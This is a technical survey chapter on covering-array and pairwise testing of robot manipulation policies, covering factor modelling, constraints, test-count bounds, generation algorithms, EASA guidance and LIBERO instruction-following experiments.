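### One factor or several

Chen and colleagues list ten kinds of image fault, such as motion blur and occlusion, each at three severities. A tester could combine kind and severity into one "image variant" factor with 30 values, make them two separate factors, or give each kind its own factor with the values none, mild, medium and strong. The choice changes the length of the array and which combinations it is guaranteed to cover. The table is for pairwise testing with six target objects. For simplicity, its first two rows leave out the undamaged image.

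| Factors | Fewest tests | What must appear |
|---|---|---|
| Image variant (30 values), target (6) | 180 | every kind at every severity with every target |
| Kind (10), severity (3), target (6) | 60 | every kind with every target, every severity with every target, every kind at every severity |
| Ten separate kinds (4 values each), target (6) | at least 24 | every kind at every severity with every target, and any two kinds together at every pair of severities |

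Suppose a policy fails whenever the image has strong motion blur and the target is the mug. With a single image variant factor, this is a combination of two values, so a strength-two array must include it. With separate factors for kind and severity, it is a combination of three values: motion blur, strong and mug. A balanced array of 60 tests pairs strong motion blur with only two of the six targets, so it may well miss the mug. To guarantee the combination, the tester needs a strength-three array, which brings the total back to 180 tests.

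The number of factors behind a failure depends on the factor model as well as the policy. The same failure can involve two factors in one model and three in another, so a statement such as "most failures need at most two factors" is meaningless without the list of factors.

Giving each kind of image fault its own factor produces strange tests, although it appears to offer the most coverage per test of the options in the table. If the four values come up equally often, an average test has seven or eight image faults at once. A policy that fails such a test may have failed for any of several reasons, and a real camera would rarely produce such an image. The tester can limit the number of faults per test, but the array then needs more tests.

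Stefani and colleagues suggest merging related conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, to reduce the number of factors. They say merging must not hide differences that matter for safety, and recommend checking this by temporarily splitting the merged ranges more finely. If a tester merges the ten image faults into "good image" and "bad image" and uses only occlusion to represent the bad ones, the tests never include motion blur.

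### Combinations that cannot occur

Some combinations are impossible, such as putting a bowl on itself. Others are possible but make the test invalid. If the "moved" position puts the bowl on the plate before the rollout starts, the robot succeeds without doing anything.

Changing the scene can also make the instruction wrong. One LIBERO task asks for the black bowl next to the cookie box. Fei and colleagues move the bowl but keep it next to the box so that the instruction still identifies it. In a factor model, this constraint is a rule that links object pose to phrasing.

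The tester has to write such rules down before building the array, because deleting bad tests afterwards can leave valid combinations untested. Suppose one test asks the robot to put the plate on the plate, in dim light with a marble table, and no other test has dim light and marble together. Deleting that test removes the nonsensical instruction, but it also removes the only test of dim light with a marble table.

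Rules can also combine to exclude a pair that no single rule mentions. Suppose the phrase "the left bowl" requires a second bowl on the table, and the tray is too large to leave room for one. Then "the left bowl" can never occur with the tray. Software that builds covering arrays has to detect such pairs, or it will search for tests that cannot exist.

Rules that exclude too much are more dangerous because the results don't reveal the mistake. Combination coverage still reaches 100%, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the excluded combinations. Stefani and colleagues therefore remove a combination only if they can show that it is impossible or not critical. In their collision-avoidance example, two aircraft that are seconds from their closest approach and far apart in altitude cannot physically come into conflict. They removed about 60% of the combinations by this and similar reasoning. Removing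 combinations merely because they are unlikely is harder to justify, and they would do so only if the certification authority agreed.

Physical laws rule out few combinations of factor values in a kitchen. An untested policy is most likely to behave unexpectedly in rare combinations, so rarity is a poor reason to exclude one, such as dim light with a raised arm.

### The same goal in other words

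Instructions can differ in both task and wording. "Put the bowl on the plate" and "set the bowl down on the plate" have the same goal, but "put the mug on the plate" has a different one, so its rollout needs a different success check. These instructions therefore have separate factors for target object, destination and phrasing.

Gao and colleagues give a usable test for telling the two apart: whether an expert would act differently. Replacing "the carrot" with "the orange object" changes the words and requires some knowledge of carrots, but the expert's movement stays the same. Replacing "carrot" with "knife", when both are on the table, changes the movement.

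Which object an instruction refers to can depend on the scene. "The orange object" refers to the carrot until the tester adds an orange as a distractor, and then it fits both objects. An adverb such as "slowly" changes how an expert would move, but a check that measures only the carrot's final position will pass a robot that throws it there.

Automatic rewriting can accidentally change an instruction's goal. Fei and colleagues used language models to rewrite instructions, including "push the plate to the front of the stove". In one version, the plate became "the flat surface used for holding food" and the front of the stove became "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment". A person following that version might reasonably push the plate to the control knobs. If the policy does the same and the simulator records a failure, the test is at fault. Somebody should read every phrasing before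 it enters the array, and building sentences from templates makes this easier because there are fewer phrasings to read.

Some tests deliberately give the policy a bad instruction. Chen and colleagues include ambiguous instructions but keep the original goal and success check, so a policy can make a sensible guess and still fail. Morgan and colleagues replace the instruction with one from another task, random English words or nothing at all. A policy that still completes the original task under the wrong instruction has ignored what it was told. A tester who mixes these values with ordinary paraphrases in one factor has to score them differently, because completing the original task is now a bad result.

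Testing only the phrasing of instructions can make a policy look better than it is. When Fei and colleagues changed the target in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object. Such a policy would still do well on any number of paraphrases. To detect this failure, the factor model must include the target object as a factor, and the scene must contain all the possible targets in every test. If the bowl is on the table only when the instruction names it, the policy can identify the target from the image alone.

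### Factors that nobody listed

A factor missing from the model still has some value in every test. Suppose the tester in the nine-factor kitchen example never thought of delays in the robot's commands. The laboratory has a fast connection, so every test runs without delay. The pairwise array covers all 709 pairs of values, and the tester reports 100% coverage.

Adding command delay as a tenth factor, with the values none, short, medium and long, creates 160 new pairs. The old tests cover only the 40 that involve no delay, so they now cover 749 of 869 pairs, or 86%, even though neither the robot nor the tests have changed. The percentage measures the share of the model's pairs that the tests cover, so it cannot show that the model is missing a factor or value.

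If a missing factor varies by itself and nobody records it, its effects look like randomness in the policy. For example, sunlight through a laboratory window changes during the day, so a policy may pass a test in the morning and fail the same test in the afternoon.

Comparing published lists is an easy way to find gaps, and it would have worked here, since LIBERO-MOR includes delays. It won't reveal a factor that all the lists lack. Records of failures in real use can also reveal missing factors, but only if someone wrote down the conditions.

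### What EASA asks for

Aviation regulators also have to describe the conditions in which a learned system should work. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which distinguishes the operational domain from the operational design domain (ODD). The operational domain is the set of conditions for which the whole system is designed, while the ODD is a more detailed description for the part that contains the learned model. A "correct and complete" definition of the ODD is a prerequisite for adequate training and test data.

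One objective in the paper is for the applicant to document how people will use the system, focusing on the operational domain and any limits and assumptions. According to the notes, scenarios should include degraded modes, in which the system is not performing as expected, and the range of one condition may depend on the value of another. A factor model expresses that dependence as a constraint.

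According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA's concept paper calls for test data that cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness. They call this a mandate, but EASA's own wording is weaker. EASA describes the paper's objectives as a first set that anticipates future guidance, and the methods for meeting them as neither definitive nor detailed. The paper also covers only aviation systems that assist or team up with people and whose models stop learning before approval.

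EASA is still working on binding rules. In June 2026 it opened a ten-week comment period on a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. EASA published its first proposed regulations in November 2025 and had not yet responded to comments on them in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply those regulations to particular areas of aviation.

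There is no settled way for an applicant to show that a list of conditions is complete. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's use into a definition of the ODD. Stefani and colleagues fill this gap with their own standard, which requires tests to cover every combination of bins that the constraints allow. For the nine factors in the kitchen, that would mean running nearly all of the 614,400 tests.

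## How the number of tests grows with factors, values and strength

Covering every pair of values, instead of every combination of the nine factors, cuts the number of kitchen tests from 614,400 to between 30 and 64. The lower figure comes from counting values, and the upper one from an array that mathematicians have known since 1938. Similar arguments show how much the list of tests grows when a tester adds a factor, splits a value or covers triples instead of pairs.

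### The fewest tests possible

The kitchen needs at least 30 tests to cover every pair because each of the six target objects has to appear with each of the five destinations. Colbourn explains that an array of strength t needs at least as many tests as the product of the numbers of values in its t largest factors. The kitchen therefore needs at least 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 tests for triples and 600 for four-way combinations. At 14.8 rollouts an hour on a hand-reset robot, 30 tests take about two hours, 150 take about ten and 600 take about 41.

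Some arrays are exactly this short. For Colosseum V2's 15 factors (the instruction, with five values, and 14 on/off changes), a pairwise array needs at least 5 × 2 = 10 tests, and ten are enough, compared with 81,920 for every combination. Each instruction appears in two tests, with every change on in one and off in the other. Across the five instructions, there are 2⁵ = 32 patterns for which test in each pair has a given change on. If two changes have patterns that match for some instructions and differ for others, all four of their on/off combinations appear. Keeping only one of each pair of opposite patterns leaves 16, enough to give each of the 14 changes its own.

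### An upper bound from random tests

The minimum number of tests is usually unknown, but a short argument about random tests gives a number that is always enough. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) starts from this argument.

Suppose there are k factors with v values each, and a tester fills in every test at random. One test contains a particular t-way combination with probability 1/vᵗ, because each of the t factors must take the right value. N tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ. There are C(k, t) × vᵗ combinations in total, so the average number missing from a random list is

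C(k, t) × vᵗ × (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ.

If this average is below 1, at least one list of N tests misses nothing, because a list cannot miss half a combination. Solving for N gives

N > ln(C(k, t) × vᵗ) / −ln(1 − 1/vᵗ).

Turning each component named in the LIBERO-Plus appendix into a factor would give a tester about 20 factors with four values each. Twenty such factors form 190 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 3,040 two-way combinations. If tests are chosen at random, the average number of missing combinations is still slightly above 1 with 124 tests and falls to about 0.95 with 125. Because that average is below 1, some list of 125 tests must cover every combination, although any particular random list of that length may well miss at least one.

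Sarkar and Colbourn improve the bound by stopping the random stage early and adding one test for each combination still uncovered. For pairs, some list of 82 random tests leaves at most 15 uncovered, so 97 tests are enough. The table gives both bounds for the 20 factors.

| Strength | Combinations to cover | Lower bound | Enough by the random argument | Enough with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
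| 2 | 3,040 | 16 | 125 | 97 |
| 3 | 72,960 | 64 | 712 | 510 |
| 4 | 1,240,320 | 256 | 3,585 | 2,424 |
| 6 | 158,760,960 | 4,096 | about 77,300 | about 47,400 |

The full set has 4²⁰ tests, or about 1.1 trillion. At 20 seconds per test, one simulator would take about 700,000 years to run the full set, 18 days to run the 77,300 six-way tests, and 42 minutes to run the 125 pairwise tests. These figures assume one run per test. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) gives bounds for arrays in which every combination must appear several times.

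The kitchen's factors have different numbers of values, so the same calculation has to be done separately for each pair of factors. The average number of missing value pairs drops below 1 at 145 tests.

### How short real arrays are

Random tests repeat many pairs that earlier tests already contain, so a planned array can be much shorter. The 1938 construction, which Grömping describes, works when the number of values per factor, q, is a prime or a power of a prime. It arranges q + 1 factors in q² tests so that every pair of values appears exactly once. With q = 8, it covers nine factors of eight values each in 64 tests. The nine kitchen factors have at most six values each, so a tester can use this array and replace each factor's surplus values with any of its real ones.

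With q = 4, the construction covers five factors in 16 tests. A sixth factor raises the minimum to 19 and a seventh to 21, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019).

For 20 factors of four values, 28 tests are enough, built by using the 16-test array twice. Each factor gets a different pair of labels, the first from 1 to 5 and the second from 1 to 4. In the first 16 tests, each factor uses the array column that matches its first label. Two factors with different first labels then take every combination of values, but two with the same first label always take equal values. In the second block of 16 tests, each factor uses the column that matches its second label, which supplies the missing unequal combinations. Four tests in this block give every factor the same value. The first block already covers those equal combinations, so the tester can drop the four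 tests, leaving 16 + 12 = 28.

The next table compares this and other arrays with the two bounds.

| Factors | Strength | Lower bound | Known array | Random argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with 4 values | 2 | 16 | 19 (the minimum) | 85 |
| 20 with 4 values | 2 | 16 | 28 | 125 |
| 20 with 6 values | 4 | 1,296 | 6,015 | about 20,300 |
| 54 with 3 values | 6 | 729 | 17,197 | 17,236 |

The figure of 6,015 tests comes from NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)*. A single program made all the arrays in that table, so shorter ones may exist. The last row gives the best array known in 2016, which was hardly shorter than the upper bound from the random argument. Sarkar and Colbourn's early-stopping method reduced that case to 13,162 tests. Clever constructions therefore save many tests for pairs, but at high strengths and with many factors they had barely improved on the random bound.

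For years, Colbourn's tables were the standard reference for such sizes. They cover strengths two to six and up to 25 values per factor, but list only the sizes, not the arrays. Grömping reports that the tables went offline in 2025 after Colbourn retired, though copies survive. NIST offers nearly 22,000 arrays to download, for factors with two to six values. In both collections, all factors in an array have the same number of values.

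### Factors are cheap, values and strength are expensive

For all but the smallest cases, the random argument's bound on the number of tests is close to vᵗ × ln(C(k, t) × vᵗ). The bound grows slowly with the number of factors k, which appears only inside the logarithm, and faster with the number of values v and the strength t, which also set the multiplier vᵗ.

| Factor model | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
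| 20 factors, 4 values each | 125 | 712 |
| 40 factors, 4 values each | 147 | 849 |
| 20 factors, 8 values each | 598 | 6,792 |

Doubling the number of factors makes the pairwise and three-way lists each less than a fifth longer. Doubling the number of values makes the pairwise list almost five times as long and the three-way list more than nine times as long.

Real arrays behave similarly. In NIST's table for six-valued factors at strength four, 5 factors need 1,628 tests, 10 need 3,713 and 20 need 6,015, so the first doubling adds about 2,100 tests and the second about 2,300. For on/off factors at strength two, the exact minimum for k factors is the smallest N for which k is at most C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉), where ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N rounded up. Six tests can therefore cover up to 10 factors, and ten tests can cover up to 126.

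When factors have different numbers of values, the two with the most values often determine the length of a pairwise list, and the rest fit in without adding tests. The 56 tests in Grömping's mixed example, for instance, have room for at least 600 on/off factors. Sherwood's *A Column Expansion Construction for Optimal and Near-Optimal Mixed Covering Arrays* gives a method for building pairwise arrays in which the number of tests equals or is close to the product of the two largest numbers of values.

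So a tester has little reason to leave out a factor that might matter. The laboratory that forgot command delay, for example, can keep its finished pairwise array and count those tests as having no delay. Each of the other three delays must be tested with every value of the nine old factors. No old factor has more than six values, so six tests per delay are enough, for a total of only 18 new rollouts.

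### Objects and textures by the hundred

Robot scenes can require many tests because some of their factors have hundreds of values. LIBERO-Plus uses 416 distractor objects and 950 scene textures. Pairing every object with every texture takes at least 416 × 950 = 395,200 tests, over 13,000 times the minimum for the whole kitchen. Running them would take three months on one simulator and about three years on a robot reset by hand. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 tasks, so it could include at most about 2.5% of these pairs, even if every task changed both the distractor and the texture.

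The count of 395,200 tests assumes one distractor per scene. Using ten per scene would reduce it to about 40,000, but if the robot failed, any of the ten might be the cause. A hundred simulators could run the full 395,200 in under a day. Covering triples would take them more than a day, because adding the six target objects raises the minimum to nearly 2.4 million tests. The minimum could be higher still, since other factors may also have hundreds of values.

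Testers can shorten such a list in three ways, and all of them weaken the guarantee.

A tester can reduce the number of tests by grouping similar values. If the textures are sorted into eight groups, such as wood, stone and cloth, and the objects into ten, covering every pair of groups takes only 80 tests, each using a random member of each chosen group. If the policy fails on every kind of stone, all ten tests with stone will fail. If it fails on only one particular marble out of about 119 stone textures, there is about an 8% chance that those ten tests include it. Grouping works best when the members of a group affect the policy in the same way, but the tester usually has to guess whether they do.

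The tester could describe the 416 objects by size (three values), shape (four), colour (six) and finish (three), and the textures by colour (six), pattern (four) and finish (three). These seven small factors replace the two huge ones, and the minimum number of tests for pairwise coverage drops to 6 × 6 = 36. A pairwise array then includes every object colour against every background colour, so it has to include a red object on a red table.

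The drawback is that one object is now a combination of several values. Suppose the policy loses sight of a shiny red mug only on a red striped cloth. This failure involved two factors in the original model, the object and the texture, but it involves five in the new one: the object's finish, colour and shape, and the cloth's colour and pattern. Guaranteeing all five-way combinations would take at least 6 × 6 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 1,728 tests. The new model also omits any detail that has no attribute, such as a logo on the mug. The four object attributes make 216 combinations, and the tester has to write rules to exclude any that match none of the 416 objects.

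**Raising the strength only for some factors.** Covering all triples in the kitchen takes at least 150 tests, because of the three factors in the instruction. A tester concerned mainly with the physical setup could cover triples only among lighting, camera pose, object pose and arm starting pose, and pairs everywhere else. The lower bound then falls to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Grömping suggests mixing strengths in this way, with a high strength for factors that have few values and a lower strength for the small number of factors that have many.

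Triples outside the chosen group are then covered only by chance. "Dim light, moved bowl, mug as target" is one of 4 × 4 × 6 = 96 combinations of its three factors, so 64 tests have roughly an even chance of including it. The tester therefore needs good reasons to expect trouble among those four factors and not elsewhere.

### Building an array one factor at a time

Few testers construct arrays by hand. A widely used algorithm, IPOG (in-parameter-order-general), starts with t factors and lists every combination of their values. It then adds the other factors one by one. For each new factor, it first fills in a value in every existing test (horizontal growth), then adds tests for any combinations still missing (vertical growth). A variant of IPOG produced NIST's downloadable arrays.

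In the earlier example, light, camera and bowl are on/off factors, where 0 means normal and 1 means changed. At strength two, IPOG begins with the four combinations of light and camera: 00, 01, 10 and 11. It then adds the bowl to each test, picking the value that covers the most new pairs. This gives 000, 011, 101 and 110, the same four tests as before, and no extra test is needed.

Adding a fourth factor, the arm's starting pose, which can be usual (0) or raised (1), creates 12 new pairs to cover, four with each of the first three factors.

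| Test | Light | Camera | Bowl | Arm | New pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | any | 1 | any | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | any | 0 | any | 1 | 1 |

In test 1, either value would cover three new pairs, so the algorithm assigns 0. In test 2, raising the arm covers three new pairs and leaving it as usual covers only two, so the algorithm assigns 1. Test 3 is another tie, so it assigns 0 again. After test 4, a shifted camera with the usual arm pose and the original camera with a raised arm are still missing. One test cannot have the camera in two places, so the algorithm adds two tests. It leaves the light and bowl unassigned in both, so their values can be set when later factors are added.

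The result has six tests, but five are enough. If IPOG had made the worse choice in test 2, leaving the arm as usual in the first three tests and raising it only in test 4, these four tests would have covered nine of the new pairs instead of ten. But one extra test, 0011, would then cover all three missing pairs: a raised arm with normal light, with the original camera and with a moved bowl. IPOG never finds this five-test list because it always picks the value that covers the most new pairs at that step.

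### Other ways to search

AETG and Microsoft's PICT, two other popular programs, build complete tests one at a time, trying to fit as many uncovered combinations as possible into each. AETG makes several candidates for each test and keeps the best, while PICT makes only one and by default returns the same list on every run. ComOpT chose its driving scenarios in much the same way.

A related method, the density algorithm, never produces a list of tests longer than the bound from the random argument. Before choosing each test, it calculates how many combinations a random test would leave uncovered on average, then builds a test that leaves no more than that uncovered. According to Sarkar and Colbourn, it has produced the smallest known arrays in many cases.

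Memory limits these methods at high strength, because the program has to record which combinations it has covered. With 54 three-valued factors at strength six, there are 18.8 billion combinations. Checking an existing array can also be slow. Grömping needed 3.5 hours with 30 parallel threads to confirm that 1,051 tests cover all four-way combinations of 1,051 three-valued factors.

Greedy programs can't determine whether a shorter list exists. Exact methods can, by translating the question "is there an array with N tests?" into equations or logical conditions and searching until they find one or rule it out. A table of results in CSPLib, a library of constraint problems, shows that covering all triples of ten on/off factors takes at least 12 tests, and that 12 are enough. The 13-test list for the word processor with ten text effects was therefore one test longer than necessary. At strength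 four, the table covers only up to six factors.

Finding the exact minimum number of tests is rarely worth the wait in a simulator, where one more test takes 20 seconds. On a robot that people reset by hand, one more test adds about four minutes each time the laboratory evaluates a new version of the policy, so a tester might let the search run overnight.

### Building around forbidden combinations

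Suppose a raised arm would hit the shifted camera, so the two can't occur together. IPOG can handle this by skipping any value that breaks the rule. In the four-factor example, the arm must now stay in its usual pose in tests 2 and 4. Test 3 gets a raised arm, because that covers three new pairs. That leaves two pairs uncovered, a raised arm with normal light and a raised arm with the bowl in its usual spot, and one extra test covers both. This test must use the original camera position, though either position would work without the rule.

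The list now has five tests, one fewer than without the rule. Here the rule only kept a greedy algorithm from making a bad choice, but rules can also change the true minimum. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five on/off factors, A to E, which need six tests without rules. Forbidding "D on, E off" leaves the minimum at six. Forbidding "C on, E off" as well lowers it to five, because E now has fewer pairs to cover and fits into the five tests that A to D need anyway. A third rule, against "B on, E off", raises it back to six, because E can then be off only when B, C and D are all off. Covering "E off" with both values of A therefore takes two tests that differ only in A, and three more tests can't cover the remaining pairs.

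For on/off factors without rules, the formula directly gives the minimum number of tests that covers all pairs. With forbidden pairs the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Serra and colleagues use integer programming, a standard technique for finding the best whole-number solution to a set of linear conditions. Their program fixes the number of tests, searches for a valid array, and then tries one test more or fewer. It relies on the finding that in good arrays each factor is on about as often as off, as far as the rules allow.

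The evaluation used 300 random problems with 10 to 50 on/off factors and 1 to 80 forbidden pairs, with a limit of 30 minutes each. Up to ten forbidden pairs generally made the shortest list of tests longer, while 20 or more sometimes made it shorter. A faster approximate version of the method solved more than twice as many problems as the exact one, and it found a list of the minimum length every time the exact one had an answer. On the problems it solved, its lists were never longer than those of AETG or ACTS, NIST's generator, though it sometimes ran out of time. The method handles only on/off factors at strength two, so it doesn't yet apply to a kitchen with six target objects.

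In 76 of the 300 problems, including all 50 with 80 forbidden pairs, the rules made a valid array impossible. ACTS still returned a list for these, so testers should check which pairs a list contains.

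## Pairwise tests of robot instructions

In October 2026 Darwish and colleagues used a pairwise array to test four VLA policies in simulation, varying only the instruction. The scene came from LIBERO-Goal, the part of LIBERO in which ten tasks share one kitchen layout and the same objects. The policies (OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π0.5) had all been trained on those tasks and completed all ten with the original wording.

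### From 234 instructions to 87

The factors were an action template, an object and a destination. Darwish and colleagues took the templates from the benchmark's instructions, for example "put … on …", "put … in …" and "open …". They took the objects from the simulator's description of the scene, including fixtures such as the stove and parts that open. Filling every template in every possible way gave 234 instructions, and pairwise selection left 90. Three of these were tasks the policies had already learned, and removing them left 87.

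That is only a 2.6-fold saving, because the pairwise list cannot be any shorter. Both totals fit a scene with nine objects, three templates that need an object and a destination, and two that need only an object. An object cannot be its own destination, so there are 9 × 8 = 72 pairs of object and destination, which give 216 instructions across the three templates. The other two templates add 2 × 9 = 18, for a total of 234. A pairwise list needs a separate test for each of the 72 pairs and for each of the 18 one-object commands, since each of those commands is itself a pair of template and object. The minimum is therefore 90.

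The array saved so little because it had only one small factor, the template, besides the two large ones. Adding four kinds of lighting and four camera poses would increase the full set to 234 × 16 = 3,744 tests, but 90 tests could still cover every pair. Darwish and colleagues point out that object positions and orientations could also become factors, but they kept these fixed to isolate the effect of the instruction.

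### Deciding what counts as a pass

LIBERO scores a rollout by checking a goal condition, such as whether the bowl is on the plate. Generated instructions often have no such condition, and for some of them, like "open the plate", nobody could write one. Darwish and colleagues therefore had a language model put each instruction into one of three groups:

- feasible (24 instructions): the robot should complete the task
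- infeasible (62): it should fail safely
- hazardous (1): it should refuse

In a blind review, human judgements matched the model's on 74 of the 87. Most of the 13 disagreements concerned the word "in". "Put the cheese in the plate" is impossible if "in" requires a container, but many people would put the cheese on the plate. The number of feasible instructions could be from 11 to 37, depending on how the disagreements are settled. People then reviewed the rollouts, wrote notes on what the robot did and tagged its behaviour.

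As with other forbidden combinations, excluding infeasible instructions before building the array is safer. Each pair of object and destination has only one test, so if that test is "put the wine bottle in the plate", no test covers putting the bottle on the plate. A tester could first label all 234 instructions as feasible or infeasible and keep the infeasible ones in a separate list.

### What the policies did

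None of the four policies completed any of the 24 feasible instructions or followed any of the other 63, so the disputed labels don't affect this result. For OpenVLA, Darwish and colleagues also counted what the robot did instead. One rollout can appear in several of the last four columns.

| Label | Tests | Followed | Did or tried a trained task | Handled an unnamed object | Caused a hazard | Froze or idled |
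|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 24 | 0 | 17 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Infeasible | 62 | 0 | 26 | 33 | 9 | 6 |
| Hazardous | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 87 | 0 | 43 | 42 | 13 | 12 |

In about half the rollouts, OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted one of its trained tasks. For example, when an instruction mentioned the plate, it tended to reach for the bowl, as in the trained task "put the bowl on the plate".

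The 13 hazards came from harmless requests. The robot tipped the wine bottle three times while failing to grasp it, and once dropped the bowl from a height. Told to "put the rack in the stove", it switched the stove on and left it on. A success rate would score this the same as standing still, which is the right response to an impossible request.

The same policies did far better when only the wording changed. Darwish and colleagues wrote 13 paraphrases of each of the ten trained tasks, three renaming the object and ten rephrasing the action. The original goal checks still applied to all 130 paraphrases. OpenVLA succeeded on 48% of them, UniVLA on 81%, OpenVLA-OFT on 88% and π0.5 on 92%.

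### Falling back on trained tasks

The policies do respond to language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in the same LIBERO-Goal kitchen that kept the starting scene fixed and swapped in the instruction for another trained task. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 each carried out the new instruction in 97% of rollouts. Given gibberish or no instruction, each policy performed a default task. OpenVLA-OFT, for instance, turned on the stove or put the bowl on it. In this kitchen, then, the policies use the instruction to select one of the ten behaviours they have learned, which explains why paraphrases often work and new requests don't.

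Instructions affect a policy's behavior less when the scene alone indicates the task. In LIBERO-Object, each task has its own arrangement of objects. When the instruction named a different object in view, OpenVLA-OFT still did the scene's usual task in at least 97% of rollouts. π0.5 did the usual task in 30% of rollouts and the requested one in 28%.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured this substitution on 50 new tasks in LIBERO layouts. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of rollouts and the original training task in 78.6%. For π0.5 the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. When the researchers removed the object used in the training task from one group of scenes, the average success rate of three policies on the requested tasks rose from 20% to 40%. The object's presence was therefore part of the cause, and a tester could make it a factor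 with two values.

Impossible requests can also trigger trained tasks. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 with instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". The robot never stayed still, and it completed one of the kitchen's ten tasks in 61% of rollouts with one version and 73% with the other. All six policies in the study started moving every time they were given an empty instruction.

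### Automating the judgement

Running 87 instructions on four policies produces 348 rollouts, and a larger array would produce too many for people to watch. Part of the review is easy to automate. Jang and colleagues checked the goals of all ten trained tasks after every step, which reveals any substitution that the robot completes. They also classed the robot as not having started only if it touched nothing, completed nothing and moved its hand less than 5 centimetres. This gives a clear criterion for passing impossible requests, at least where the robot should do nothing.

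For feasible requests, a tester can write one check for a template such as "put X on Y" and fill in the names, because every instruction of that form has the same kind of goal. In *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents wrote such checks. They split an instruction like "store the bottle of water in the fridge" into opening the fridge, picking up the bottle, placing it inside and closing the door, then wrote a check for each step. On two benchmarks, these checks detected about as many failures as handwritten ones and also located the step that went wrong. The method assumes that the instruction's goal is clear, so it wouldn't settle what "in the plate" means.

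Another option is to show a vision-language model the recording and ask whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77. If it wrongly passed 23% of failures, a policy that completed none of the 24 feasible instructions would appear to have completed five or six. The number could be higher, because the models tended to report success when the evidence was unclear. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), where models had to classify how a rollout ended, none exceeded about 63% accuracy, and some often reported that the gripper had touched an object when it had touched nothing. Human review was the safer way to check a result as extreme as zero out of 24.

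A tester can also use metamorphic testing, which compares two rollouts without knowing the goal of either. Changing "pick the apple" to "grab the apple" should leave the robot's path nearly the same, while changing it to "don't pick the apple" should alter the path. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) applied five such rules to five policies. With a tolerance of 20 centimetres, the comparisons flagged 1,991 cases that the goal checks had passed, but missed 1,776 that the goal checks had failed. A policy that always performs the same trained task would pass the "grab" comparison, so a tester also needs rules that require the path to change, like the "don't" one.

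### Which pairs cause the failures?

In a deterministic simulator, a passing test rules out every pair it contains as something that always causes failure. None of the 24 feasible tests passed, so the array ruled out no pairs. The trained tasks rule out a few. For example, "put the bowl on the plate" succeeds, so neither the bowl, the plate, nor the two together always cause failure. But each new pair of object and destination appears in only one test, with one template. If "put the wine bottle on the plate" fails, the tester can't tell whether the bottle and the plate always fail together or only with that template.

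The simplest explanation is that these policies fail on almost any request outside their ten trained tasks. If so, a few randomly chosen new instructions would have exposed the problem just as well. The array did show that the failure extends across the whole scene and isn't due to one awkward object. Pairwise coverage becomes more useful once a policy passes some of the new tests, because the failures can then point to particular combinations.

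The policies may still be able to follow some new instructions, even though they passed none of the 24. If the 24 were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 12%. π0.5 did better in *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026). Hou and Zhao generated every physically valid combination of object, destination and action in LIBERO scenes, confirmed in the simulator that each of the 59 new tasks was possible, and ran each one 20 times. π0.5 succeeded in 21.4% of rollouts overall and 30% on the nine tasks in LIBERO-Goal scenes. Success on tasks with a new object ranged from 0% to 80%, so the choice of tasks makes a large difference.

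Because some of their tests passed, Hou and Zhao could see which part of the instruction caused failures most often. π0.5 succeeded in 29.3% of rollouts when the instruction named a new object, but in none of 260 when it named a new destination. However, 12 of the 13 new-destination tasks came from the LIBERO-Spatial scenes, so the result may not apply to other layouts.

Darwish and colleagues used one scene with fixed object positions and ran each instruction once. Their simulator was deterministic, so repeating a test unchanged would have given the same result, but moving the bowl a few centimetres might have changed it. Jang and colleagues found that changing the policy's random seed left overall rates stable but often changed the result from a single starting scene. One rollout per instruction is therefore weak evidence about that instruction, but four policies each failed 24 times out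 of 24, which is strong evidence of a general problem.

### Instruction grids with known training pairs

A smaller experiment in *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) located the failure more precisely by controlling what the policies had learned. Each instruction was to pick up a coloured cube and place it on a coloured plate, with four cube colours and four plate colours making 16 instructions. The policies trained only on the four instructions with matching colours, which together covered every cube and every plate. With ordinary training, π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 succeeded in at least 98.8% of rollouts on the trained pairs, but in only 1.1% to 8.4% on the other 12. The policies therefore failed because the combinations were new, not because a cube or plate was unfamiliar.

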